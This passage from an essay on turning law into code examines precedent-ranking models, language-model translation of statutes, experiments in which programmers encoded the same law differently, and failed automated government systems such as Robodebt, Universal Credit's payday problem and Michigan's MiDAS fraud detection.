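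They illustrated this with three old cases about people chasing wild animals when someone else interfered. In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor used the same cases for a model that links each feature of a case to a value that a decision would promote. The person chasing the animal had not caught it in any of the three cases. A decision against that person therefore promoted certainty, because a rule that only capture counts leaves less to argue about.

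| Case | Values on the pursuer's side | Values on the other side | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson v. Post* (1805): a fox, hunted for sport on open land | None | Certainty | The other side |
| *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707): ducks, lured to the pursuer's own pond for sale | Productive work, secure property | Certainty | The pursuer |
| *Young v. Hitchens* (1844): fish, almost enclosed in a net at sea, taken by a rival | Productive work | Certainty, productive work | The other side |

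Each decision shows something about how courts rank the values. *Keeble* shows that productive work and secure property together outweigh certainty. A program can apply that ranking to a new case, such as one in which a neighbour frightens fish away from a fish farmer's nets in her own lake. The values on each side are the same as in *Keeble*, so the farmer should win.

Suppose a fisherman at sea has almost closed his net when a tourist on a jet ski scatters the fish for fun. Productive work favors the fisherman and certainty favors the tourist, and no precedent compares those two values alone. Perhaps productive work outweighs certainty by itself, so the fisherman wins, and Keeble would have won even on someone else's land. *Young* fits that theory because both sides there were working. Or perhaps productive work outweighs certainty only when combined with secure property, so the tourist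 wins. Both theories explain all three precedents. Bench-Capon and Sartor proposed comparing such theories by qualities like simplicity and how many cases they explain, but somebody has to decide how much each quality counts.

This is real progress on `exclusion_defeats_purpose`, because the ranking of purposes that a programmer earlier had to invent now comes at least partly from courts. But a person still has to list the values, say which features promote them, and describe the new case in those terms. If a court later wants to protect the ducks for their own sake, someone must add a value that none of the old decisions ranked.

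Heydari and Leowald describe a related approach by the philosopher John Horty, which ranks reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle prohibited in the park because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. That decision ranks danger above recreation, so a later court must also exclude a fast motor scooter. For a child's tricycle, the only reason is recreation, so the court must let it in. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision extends the ranking.

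Heydari and Leowald suggest that the unsettled area will shrink as precedents accumulate. This will happen if courts rank reasons faster than new ones appear, as they may in a field where little changes. But before the ranking helps, a court must also decide that the scooter is fast enough to be dangerous, and the parties could argue at length over one with a top speed of eight miles an hour.

### Language models as translators

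Encoding a statute by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day and risks burning out. At that rate, the French tax code would take one person 700 to 875 working days, and the legislature would keep amending it in the meantime. Language models could produce the first draft with almost no human effort.

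Horner and colleagues had several models translate part of an Australian code on how telephone companies treat their customers. The target was defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligations, permissions and prohibitions to rules with exceptions. The provision on closing a customer's complaint looks roughly like this:

```
r1: complaint                   => obligation: do not close it
r2: complaint, customer agrees  => permission: close it
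r2 prevails over r1
```

The logic reaches a conclusion only if a rule supports it and every rule that supports the opposite either doesn't apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. If the customer agrees, both rules apply and `r2` prevails.

The models' mistakes were often small changes to the text that greatly altered its effect. One draft listed the situations in which a company may close a complaint but left out the general ban on closing it. Another turned permission to close a complaint into a duty, an error that better instructions removed. Others joined conditions with "and" where the text meant "or". Horner and colleagues report promising overall agreement with experts' versions, but they also found that a model could translate the same passage differently even on settings meant to prevent this.

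An average can mislead under the scoring method Horner and colleagues use. They check each rule on five points, in order, and once a rule fails a point it also loses the later ones. Suppose a model writes five rules for a passage and its only mistake is to turn a permission into a duty. That rule passes the first two checks and scores 0.4, so the passage scores (4 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.88. But a company that ran the code would close complaints it was free to keep open. Horner and colleagues therefore also report a stricter score, which counts only perfect passages.

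Wiles found similar errors in a much smaller test. He asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four legal statements into another logic of obligations. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. Two placed a duty on the wrong people, although the model's comment in the code for one of them described the right result. The third measured a distance with the wrong geometry. Four statements are far too few to give an error rate, and today's models are much better. The test is more useful as a warning that running the code doesn't reveal such mistakes.

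The same caution applies to a figure that Heydari and Leowald quote from a 2025 study of French tax law, in which GPT-4.1 produced valid Catala code 88.8% of the time. "Valid" there means that the code obeys Catala's grammar, so a program that wrongly gives the widow a limit of $50,000 would also count as valid.

### Checking the argument by machine

Heydari and Leowald want to combine language models with a proof checker, as researchers in mathematics have done with great success. A model would translate the legal materials into an extended version of Catala, and a small, separate program would check, for instance, that the rules don't contradict one another and that every input leads to some result. If the translation failed, the model would try again. Developers could also use the checker's results to train better models.

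The checker gives two levels of guarantee. For calculations such as deadlines, it certifies that the result follows from the encoded rules. For open-textured questions, it certifies only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps connect properly. In a dispute over whether a law restricts a right too much, for example, the checker could reject an argument that omitted one of the affected rights, but it could not determine whether the argument gave each right enough weight. The worked examples range from German procedural deadlines to the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution.

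The second guarantee is modest but useful, since lawyers do forget steps, and a judge could see exactly which premises were in dispute. The first is weaker than it sounds. Heydari and Leowald write that the checker verifies the translation, but it can verify only the translation's internal consistency and any other properties that someone has stated formally. A rule that puts a duty on the wrong people, like two of those in Wiles's test, can still be consistent. Mathematicians face the same problem when they state a theorem formally, but a theorem is usually short enough for an expert to read carefully, while a tax code is too long. If developers train a model on the checker's results alone, it may get better at writing consistent code that misstates the law.

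### Which provisions formalise well

The successful projects mostly concern amounts, dates, thresholds and family relationships. Wiles explains that tax suits software because the inputs are mostly numbers, already stored in digital form, and each can be traced to a document such as a payslip. The reasoning applied to them is largely arithmetic. People who cheat usually do so before the calculation, by putting a payment in the wrong category, so the software does the arithmetic correctly but arrives at the wrong tax.

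A programmer can easily write terms like "reasonable" and "good faith" into a rule as conditions, such as `acted_in_good_faith`, but the rule only works if someone can determine whether the condition is met, which is the hard part. The program can ask a person, or the programmer can replace the term with a number. Another option is s(LAW), a language that Grimmelmann describes, which returns several answers depending on how someone resolves the ambiguity. For example, an official might learn that a family qualifies for a school place only if its reason for moving was "reasonable". That could save the official a lot of work, and it shows the family what to argue about.

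Many provisions combine both kinds of condition. German procedural deadlines, one of Heydari and Leowald's examples, are about as close to pure calculation as law gets. If a party has one month to respond from 31 January, the period ends on the last day of February. But German civil procedure also lets a court excuse a party who missed certain deadlines through no fault of their own. A program can calculate that a response arrived two days late, but the court has to decide whether a lawyer who was in hospital that week should have arranged for a colleague to send it.

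## Experiments on people who encode and apply rules

Most projects that turned a statute into software produced only one program, so they can't show whether other careful programmers would have written the same one. A few researchers have tested this by giving several people the same law to encode. Others have asked how people judge cases in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict, and their results suggest which of a program's decisions people would accept.

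### One commute and 52 programs

A speed limit should be one of the easiest laws to encode, because the program only has to compare two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of one. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), they were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. The programmers received speeds recorded by a Toyota Prius's on-board computer during a commute and a file of realistic speed limits. They had two weeks to write programs that found violations and issued mock tickets.

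The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy, and explained it aloud.

According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets for the commute of about an hour, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Students who followed the letter of the law were particularly likely to write programs that issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

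The gap is so large because a speed limit doesn't define what counts as one offence. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket, so the question rarely comes up. When a sensor takes a reading every second, the programmer must decide how many offences to count. The programmer must also decide whether to allow drivers the 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit that most police officers tolerate.

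A hypothetical trip shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a car drives for an hour, mostly at 60, on a road with a limit of 65. It does 66 for 40 seconds downhill, 70 for 200 seconds while passing a line of lorries, and later 78 for a minute. The sensor records the car's speed once per second.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 65 | 300 |
| Each continuous stretch above 65 | 3 |
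| Each continuous stretch more than 5 mph over the limit | 1 (the minute at 78) |
| Each continuous stretch above 65 that lasts over three minutes | 1 (the 200 seconds at 70) |
| An average speed above 65 for the whole trip | 0 |

At $100 a ticket, the driver owes between $0 and $30,000, depending on the program. Two of the programs issue a single ticket, but for different stretches of driving. All five are defensible readings of "do not exceed 65", although the public probably wouldn't accept the first.

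The real commute also included hills, where the Prius exceeded the speed limit even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. A program that follows the letter of the law would fine a driver who had taken every reasonable step to obey it. The researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and that the other would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

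A follow-up article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), argues that legislatures wrote such laws expecting lenient and incomplete enforcement. A $150 fine may be sensible if police catch a driver once every few years, but not if a sensor catches every lapse. The article therefore recommends that an agency automating one stage of enforcement, such as detection, deliberately keep human judgement or delay at another. A legislature could instead lower the fine to suit perfect detection, perhaps to 50 cents a minute. That might work well, but it would be a new law rather than a translation of the old one.

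No police officers took part in the experiment, and 52 officers given the same data might have disagreed just as much. The students also had no legal training. The results therefore show that a speed limit does not determine a single program, but they don't show that programs enforce it less consistently than people do.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller test with coders who had legal training. In late 2020, three research assistants translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic, the logic of duties and exceptions that Horner and colleagues later tried with language models. The three had already worked together on a project about encoding legislation, though their programming experience varied.

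In the first week, each coder worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on four exceptions to copyright, which cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. The second week began with a two-hour meeting at which the coders agreed on a list of "atoms", the basic true-or-false statements, such as "is a person", from which they would build rules. Each coder then worked alone on three other sections, which set out what copyright covers and what infringes it.

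Witt and colleagues compared the files with a program that looked for matching text. For each pair of coders, the measure was:

```
similarity = items that both coders wrote /
             average number of items per coder
```

They then tidied the files by hand and compared them again. The averages for the three pairs were:

| | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
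| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The 1.01% comes from one pair of coders, who scored 3.03%; the other two pairs scored zero. The two coders in that pair wrote 43 and 24 rules, so a score of 3.03% means they had about one rule in common.

These figures exaggerate how far the coders disagreed about the law. The tidying mostly standardised capital letters, deleted words like "the" and put verbs in the present tense, and it raised agreement on terms in the first week from about 4% to 40%. Even the tidied figures count some equivalent rules as different, for example when one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two. Coders also differed in how finely they split the text. For the exception on research or study, one used a single atom where another used eight, with separate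 atoms for lecturing and teaching.

The benefit of agreeing on terms is hard to judge too. Coders who share a list of terms will obviously use more of the same terms, and the sections in the second week may simply have been easier to encode consistently. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly compare the two weeks and that three people are too few for general conclusions.

Some of the differences could still affect a case. One provision gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", a right over the commercial rental of sound recordings that reproduce it. Two coders handled the words about computer programs differently. Simplified, their versions are:

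```
Coder 1:  literary work, not a computer program => rental right

Coder 2:  literary work    => rental right
          computer program => no rental right   (this rule prevails)
```

Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and find the first more straightforward. But as they describe the logic, a rule applies only once all its conditions are established. So if nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program, the first version appears to give no rental right, while the second gives one. The coders have in effect made different choices about who must prove what. The first encoding of the British Nationality Act involved a similar choice about the abandoned baby. Comparing the text of the files can't separate this kind of difference from a difference in capital letters. It would be more informative to run all three coders' files on the same hundred sets of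 facts and count how often the results differ.

The coders also ran into vague words, ambiguous sentence structure, incomplete lists of examples and overlaps between sections. They had been told to encode only the statute, not the court decisions that interpret it. Witt and colleagues propose a separate step, "legal alignment", in which people with legal expertise check the code against the meaning that courts have given the text. They expect this to settle many of the difficulties, but not uncertainty about the facts of a future case. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that other researchers have recently questioned the value of word-for-word encoding and tried out different strategies of interpretation.

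### Teams with and without a lawyer

A common suggestion for avoiding bad translations is to put a lawyer and a programmer on the same team, as the Catala project does. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested this with 25 people in fifteen teams. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, mostly students, and the other six each paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asked users about their situation and predicted whether a passage of the US Bankruptcy Code applied to them.

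The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts for fraud, child support and alimony. It also lists certain student loans, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose the passage because courts agree on one point in it and disagree on another.

Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately. Someone who owes both child support and a medical bill must still pay the support, but can have the medical bill cancelled. A correct tool would therefore advise the user about each type of debt in the passage. Only two of the fifteen tools did this. One came from the nine teams without a law student, and the other came from the six teams that included a law student.

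The computer scientists mostly looked for the meaning in the words themselves. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape all their debts by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this didn't seem right, "but that seems like what it's saying". Some searched for the word "dependents" without mentioning bankruptcy, and one of them found a definition from tax law and looked no further.

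The law students spent a median of 31 minutes on research, compared with 7 for the computer scientists, and checked whether later courts had overruled the cases they found. But much of this knowledge did not reach the code. One law student told a partner that if the user answered "yes" to the first question, the section applied and "we're done". A tool that followed this instruction would never ask about the user's other debts. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the finished tool.

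Courts disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most require debtors to prove that repaying the loan would leave them without a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to continue for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two regions use a more lenient test that lets the judge weigh any relevant circumstances. Escher and colleagues found that the tools typically made the law look stricter than it is. Such mistakes are hard to detect because a debtor who reads that they don't qualify may never ask a court.

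None of the participants recognised the errors in their tools. But they were students with a few hours to work, and Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at a legal hackathon or a small charity, rather than at a company that has refined its tax software for decades. With so few teams, one more correct tool in either group would change the comparison considerably. The study therefore can't show that lawyers don't help, but it does show that a team with a legally trained member can still get a settled point wrong.

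### Interpretation or poor instructions?

A defender of hardcoding could say that these experiments only show what happens when programmers get poor instructions, and this explains some of the results well. Much of the mismatch in the copyright files came from notation, and a stricter style guide would reduce it. Horner and colleagues had a similar problem with language models, and checked whether the models chose meaningful names for atoms and reused them. The main errors in the bankruptcy tools were plain mistakes, since courts agree on how to treat a person with several debts. A bankruptcy lawyer who tested the finished tools would probably have found these errors.

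The speeding tickets are harder to explain this way. Even a careful reading of "speed limit 65" would not have settled how many offences there are in 200 seconds at 70, so someone had to decide. The researchers concluded that programs can vary widely unless the legislature or the police draft a specification and test the software rigorously. But an official who specifies "one ticket per continuous stretch, with a tolerance of 5 miles an hour" has already interpreted the law, and arguably added to it.

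Better instructions therefore move the interpretation from the programmer to whoever writes the specification. This at least lets a legislature interpret the rules publicly, as with the European rules on drivers' rest. The researchers who ran the speeding experiment warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors. According to Robohub, they believe even small details can require a decision by someone with the authority to make rules.

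So encoding a law involves interpretation wherever the text leaves open a choice that affects the result, and even a speed limit leaves several. This counts against the idea that a programmer can simply copy a law into code. We still don't know how closely programs would agree if the programmers all worked from a detailed specification. A specification is also a text, so some disagreement would probably remain, but it might be small enough for a legislature to accept.

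### Whether people want the letter enforced

Even if officials agree on a specification, people may reject the program's decisions. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, studied when people think someone deserves punishment for breaking a rule. In three of their five experiments, with 81, 61 and 60 participants, adults recruited online imagined that they had broken the letter of a rule, its spirit or both.

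| Situation | What the driver broke | Said it was illegal | Said it violated the law's intention | Said they should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 mph with a limit of 55 | Letter | 75.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| 87 mph with a limit of 55 | Both | 90.2% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Parked across a line, towards a wall | Letter | 87.1% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Parked across a line, into another space | Both | 93.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
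| Disabled driver in a disabled space, in a friend's car without the required plate | Letter | 83.3% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| Driver without a disability in a disabled space, in a car with the plate | Spirit | 23.3% | 80.0% | 33.3% |

In the speeding experiment, nobody thought they should get a ticket for doing 57, although three-quarters said it was illegal. This could mean that people forgive small violations. The parking experiment was meant to rule that out by comparing two cars that both crossed a line, only one of which took up somebody else's space. Participants were much more willing to accept a ticket for the car that took up the space.

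Garcia and colleagues emphasise that in the last experiment a third of the drivers who had broken only the spirit of the rule thought they should get a ticket. But more than half of the disabled drivers, who had broken only its letter, also thought they should get one. The difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It doesn't suggest that the spirit matters more than the letter, and the experiments together are better evidence that people care about both.

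To find out what else might explain people's judgements, Garcia and colleagues also showed participants a news report about a homeowner who had shot dead a 72-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, in a state whose "stand your ground" law might have protected the homeowner. Among the 40 people whose answers they analysed, those who thought the shooting violated the law's intention tended to blame the homeowner more, even after allowing for factors such as how serious they considered the offence. This is only a correlation, and participants who already blamed the homeowner may have decided afterwards that the law was never meant to protect him.

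An undergraduate thesis from the same university shows another difficulty in measuring the spirit of a rule. Gordon and Garcia, in *The Letter Versus The Spirit of The Law*, told 108 students and alumni about a lake where the law allows five trout a day. On average, participants said the law would let them catch 5.08 fish before they got a ticket, and that 5.75 would be fair. Gordon and Garcia interpret the difference as a "buffer zone" between the letter and the spirit, which they expect to be wide for jaywalking and almost absent for murder. But the survey accepted only answers of five or more, so anyone who thought four fish would be fairer couldn't say so.

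### Whether people think the rule was broken

In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida report experiments based on Hart and Fuller's dispute about vehicles in the park. They asked people whether someone had broken a rule, which is a different question from whether that person deserves a ticket. They found that the rule's text affected people's answers more strongly than its purpose did. The rule's moral purpose affected how people interpreted it in conditions that favoured a spontaneous answer, but people kept more closely to the text in conditions that encouraged analysis.

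These results fit those of Garcia and colleagues fairly well. People often seem to use a rule's wording to decide whether someone broke it, and its purpose to decide what should happen next. The driver doing 57 has broken the law but shouldn't get a ticket. An officer can act on both judgements by noticing the speed and letting the driver go. A program that issues a ticket as soon as it detects a violation has no separate step for the second judgement, so it may apply the rule as people understand it and still give a result that none of them wants.

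People's sense of a word can also be a matter of degree. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes a study in which participants saw pairs of possible vehicles and, in one condition, chose the better example of a vehicle from each pair. The method turns many such choices into a score for each object. A program controlling a park's gate could use these scores, but someone would still have to choose the score at which the gate closes.

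Hannikainen and colleagues found in 2022 that legal training and the need to coordinate with others both make people favour a rule's text. Coordination is a good reason to do so. Suppose two strangers must give the same answer about whether a toy car is allowed in the park, without talking. One may think the rule is meant to keep the park quiet, and the other that it protects pedestrians, but they both know what the sign says. The wording is the safest thing to agree on, even if neither thinks it is the best guide to what the park needs.

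This is a point in favour of hardcoding, especially for people who do business with strangers and have no reason to share their values. But it supports code less than it supports rules written in words, because strangers who can't read a program can't use it to coordinate.

Leniency also carries a risk that these experiments did not measure. Garcia and colleagues suggest that officers might judge some drivers by the spirit of a law but hold those who look foreign to its letter, and then cite the letter to justify it. In a 55 zone, a speed camera with a published tolerance of 5 miles an hour would prevent that and still spare everyone doing 57. It would come closer to what participants wanted than a camera with no tolerance, but drivers would soon treat 60 as the limit, and someone fined for doing 61 would be as annoyed as someone fined for doing 57 under the stricter camera.

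## Government decisions made by fixed programs

A speed camera with a published tolerance still applies a limit that a legislature chose. In some other public systems, the agency sends out whatever result the program produces, so the program has in effect become the rule. Three of these systems, in Australia, Britain and Michigan, failed badly enough that judges or official reviewers examined them.

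Such a system can produce bad results for different reasons. The code may not match the law (a translation error). The code may follow the law correctly, but the law may give results its makers had no reason to want (a bad rule). Or the agency may have removed someone who would have made an exception or noticed a mistake (missing discretion).

Imagining a conscientious official applying the written law by hand helps to tell these faults apart. If the official would have reached the right answer, the code mistranslated the law. If the law would have bound the official to the same bad answer, the fault lies in the law. If the official could lawfully have stopped to ask a question, the system lacked discretion. One system can have several of these faults, but only some of them support the argument from purpose. A translation error does not, because better programmers can fix it without resolving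 any question of interpretation.

### Australia's averaged incomes

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. By law, these benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the department took its income figures from annual tax records. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

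The difference between the law and the program comes down to one line:

```
law:       income = amount earned in this fortnight
Robodebt:  income = amount earned in the whole year / 26
```

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July, when Australia's tax year starts, to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The worker truthfully reports no income for all 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax records show $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

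| | Income counted per fortnight | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Debt after 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the law | $0 | $550 | $550 | $0 |
| Under Robodebt | $1,000 | $100 | $550 | $5,850 |

Averaging could also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rules, a person who earned and did not report $2,600 in one fortnight on benefits, and earned nothing else all year, should repay $550. The average is $100 a fortnight, so the program would find no debt.

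The method works only for people with steady earnings all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such earnings. The method suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking their tax refunds or money from their bank accounts. Some of these people did owe money, and the settlement has a category for those who, after a proper recalculation, owed at least as much as the government had collected. But an average alone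 gave the government no legal basis for demanding money from anyone.

Robodebt was a translation error under the hand-application test, because an official who followed the statute would have asked what the worker earned in each fortnight. The statute's plain words already required actual earnings, so even a strict textualist would have rejected the program, and the official did not need to rely on section 15AA's instruction to read the law for its purpose.

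Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and a briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful. It cleared the four other people the royal commission had referred to it, including the former minister Scott Morrison. More careful programming would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in what the department asked the programmers to build.

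The lack of discretion made the damage worse. The department let people respond but treated silence as proof of a debt. Some demands went back to income from 2010–11, and few people keep payslips from a casual job for five years. An official required to establish the debt before demanding money would have had to find out about those earnings or drop the matter.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also uncovered thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen when they settled a class action for $112 million in 2021. In June 2026 the Federal Court set aside that settlement's orders and approved a further payment of up to $548.5 million,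 including $475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. In 2015 the government had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### Two paydays in one month

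Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, has the kind of data that Robodebt lacked. Most employers report each wage payment to the tax authority, which passes the figure on. A computer then works out the claimant's award for each "assessment period", a month counted from the date of the original claim. Under Regulation 54, earnings for a period are "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period".

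The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes the case of Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter. She claimed universal credit on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of the month. Parents like Johnson had a "work allowance" of £192 in each period, and every pound they earned above it reduced their award by 63p.

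In March 2018 the last day of the month was a Saturday and the day before it was Good Friday, so wages due at the end of the month arrived on Thursday 29 March. That was two days before Johnson's next period began. With a maximum award of about £950, the calculation ran roughly as follows:

| Assessment period | Paydays | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 30 March | 28 February and 29 March | 63% of (£944 − £192) = £473.76 | £476.24 |
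| 31 March to 29 April | None | £0 | £950.00 |
| **Total** | | **£473.76** | **£1,426.24** |
| Two periods with one payday each | One in each | 2 × 63% of (£472 − £192) = £352.80 | £1,547.20 |

Johnson's award therefore fell from about £774, the figure for a period with one payday, to £476 and then doubled, although her circumstances had not changed. She also permanently lost £120.96, because she had no wages to set the allowance against in the period without a payday. This happened four times in 2018, costing her £484, close to the £500 a year she told the court she was losing. The sister of another claimant in the case, Claire Woods, had assessment periods that started on the 15th of the month and never had the problem. Woods turned down a promotion and gave up a planned career in the health service, which pays on the last working day of the month. She instead took secretarial and waitressing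 work with paydays less likely to cause the problem.

The judges disagreed about whether the computer was applying the regulation correctly. The High Court had read "based on" and "in respect of" as allowing a payment to be moved to the month it was for. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading "with some reluctance". Lady Justice Rose reasoned that regulation 54 also had to cover bonuses, commissions and tradesmen's lump sums, and that the High Court's reading left it unclear which of these to adjust. She also held that if the drafters meant a computer to do the calculation, a court could take that aim into account. Considering the regulation's purpose therefore led her to the mechanical reading, because one of its purposes was to be easy to automate.

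Johnson and the other claimants won on a different ground, irrationality. English courts can strike down a government decision as irrational if no reasonable authority could have made it, which is a very high bar. The government admitted that the effect on the claimants was arbitrary and served no policy, but argued that the system needed clear lines and automatic processing. Its witnesses said rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and correcting one case by hand would take an hour and a half.

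Rose accepted that any large scheme needs clear lines and will produce hard cases. But this problem recurred several times a year, might affect 85,000 claimants, and was entirely predictable from a calendar. It also made some claimants feel they would be better off not working, when the main aim of Universal Credit was to encourage work. The regulations already contained many narrow exceptions, which programmers had added "without fatally upsetting the computer". She could not believe they were unable to add one that recognised two similar payments around a weekend and moved the second. Lord Justice Underhill said the exception would support the principle of monthly assessment rather than undermine it.

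The double counting was mainly the fault of a bad rule. The program translated regulation 54 correctly, and an official with a calculator would have had to reach the same figures. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system, which is partly fair because the department wrote the regulation with the computer in mind. A language like Catala would not have flagged the bad rule, since exactly one rule applied to each payment.

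The drafters could have foreseen the problem with early wage payments. At a workshop in January 2012, officials estimated that weekends and bank holidays would affect 30 million benefit payments a year, and recommended paying those early, "much like in work". They evidently knew that employers also paid wages early, but the court found no sign that anyone had told the minister how this would affect awards.

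The UK's *Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* came into force in November 2020. If two monthly payments from one job fall in the same period, the minister "may, for the purposes of maintaining a regular pattern", count one of them in a different period. The repair gives the minister discretion tied to a stated purpose, which defenders of hardcoding hope to avoid. Officials could probably automate most uses of this discretion, but the law no longer requires the result that applying the rule mechanically would produce.

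The program was still using the unlawful method months after the Court of Appeal ruled against it in June 2020. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four awards that the department had calculated that way, including one from August 2020 and one from November 2020.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud by people claiming benefits. In many cases the program also made the finding of fraud itself. By August 2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

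That figure is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, not the error rate for all the claims the agency handled, most of which may have gone through without trouble. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency demanded that people it accused repay their benefits, plus a 400% fine and interest. Someone who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest.

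A second batch of about 28,000 cases allows a rough comparison, because staff had some part in them. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of these and reversed 44%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives 47.5% for the cases it reviewed that year. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, but the agency had not assigned cases at random, and the easier ones may have gone to staff. Even with staff involved, nearly half the findings reviewed were wrong, perhaps because officials who start from a computer's accusation don't examine it closely.

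The cause is less clear than in the other two cases because the agency did not publish the algorithm. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a fault in importing data which led the program to accuse people, often, without the information it needed. Lawsuits also alleged that it accepted employers' statements that workers had quit when they had been laid off. These would be errors of fact and of programming. But fraud ordinarily means that someone knew a statement was false, which a mismatch between two records can't show. A caseworker could have called to ask. The lack of discretion was therefore probably the most serious fault, and the state's remedy is consistent with that, since employees now investigate and make the findings.

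The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that there was a $20 million settlement. The state's own reviews suggest a somewhat lower number, about 33,000 false findings across the two batches if the reversal rate in the second batch held for all 28,000 cases.

### When the calculation works

These systems attracted inquiries because they failed, so they are poor evidence of how often government programs fail. Universal Credit itself is a useful comparison. The government expected it to reach about 6.5 million households, half of them in work, and to pay each award within seven days of the end of the assessment period. It adjusts most employees' awards to their wages without their having to report anything. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations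 2020* (2020) says that the payday problem affected less than 1% of working claimants. Even the 85,000 mentioned in court would be under 3% of the working households the government expected. Rose agreed that, when a claimant's receipts vary, counting the money that actually arrived is sensible in the great majority of cases.

Neither percentage is an overall error rate, since Universal Credit could have other faults that nobody has challenged in court. But Universal Credit is still very different from a system that is wrong in 93% of the findings reviewed. It handles millions of varied cases a month, and its one well-known flaw affects a small share of them. France's tax authority has also used a program to calculate income tax for more than three decades.

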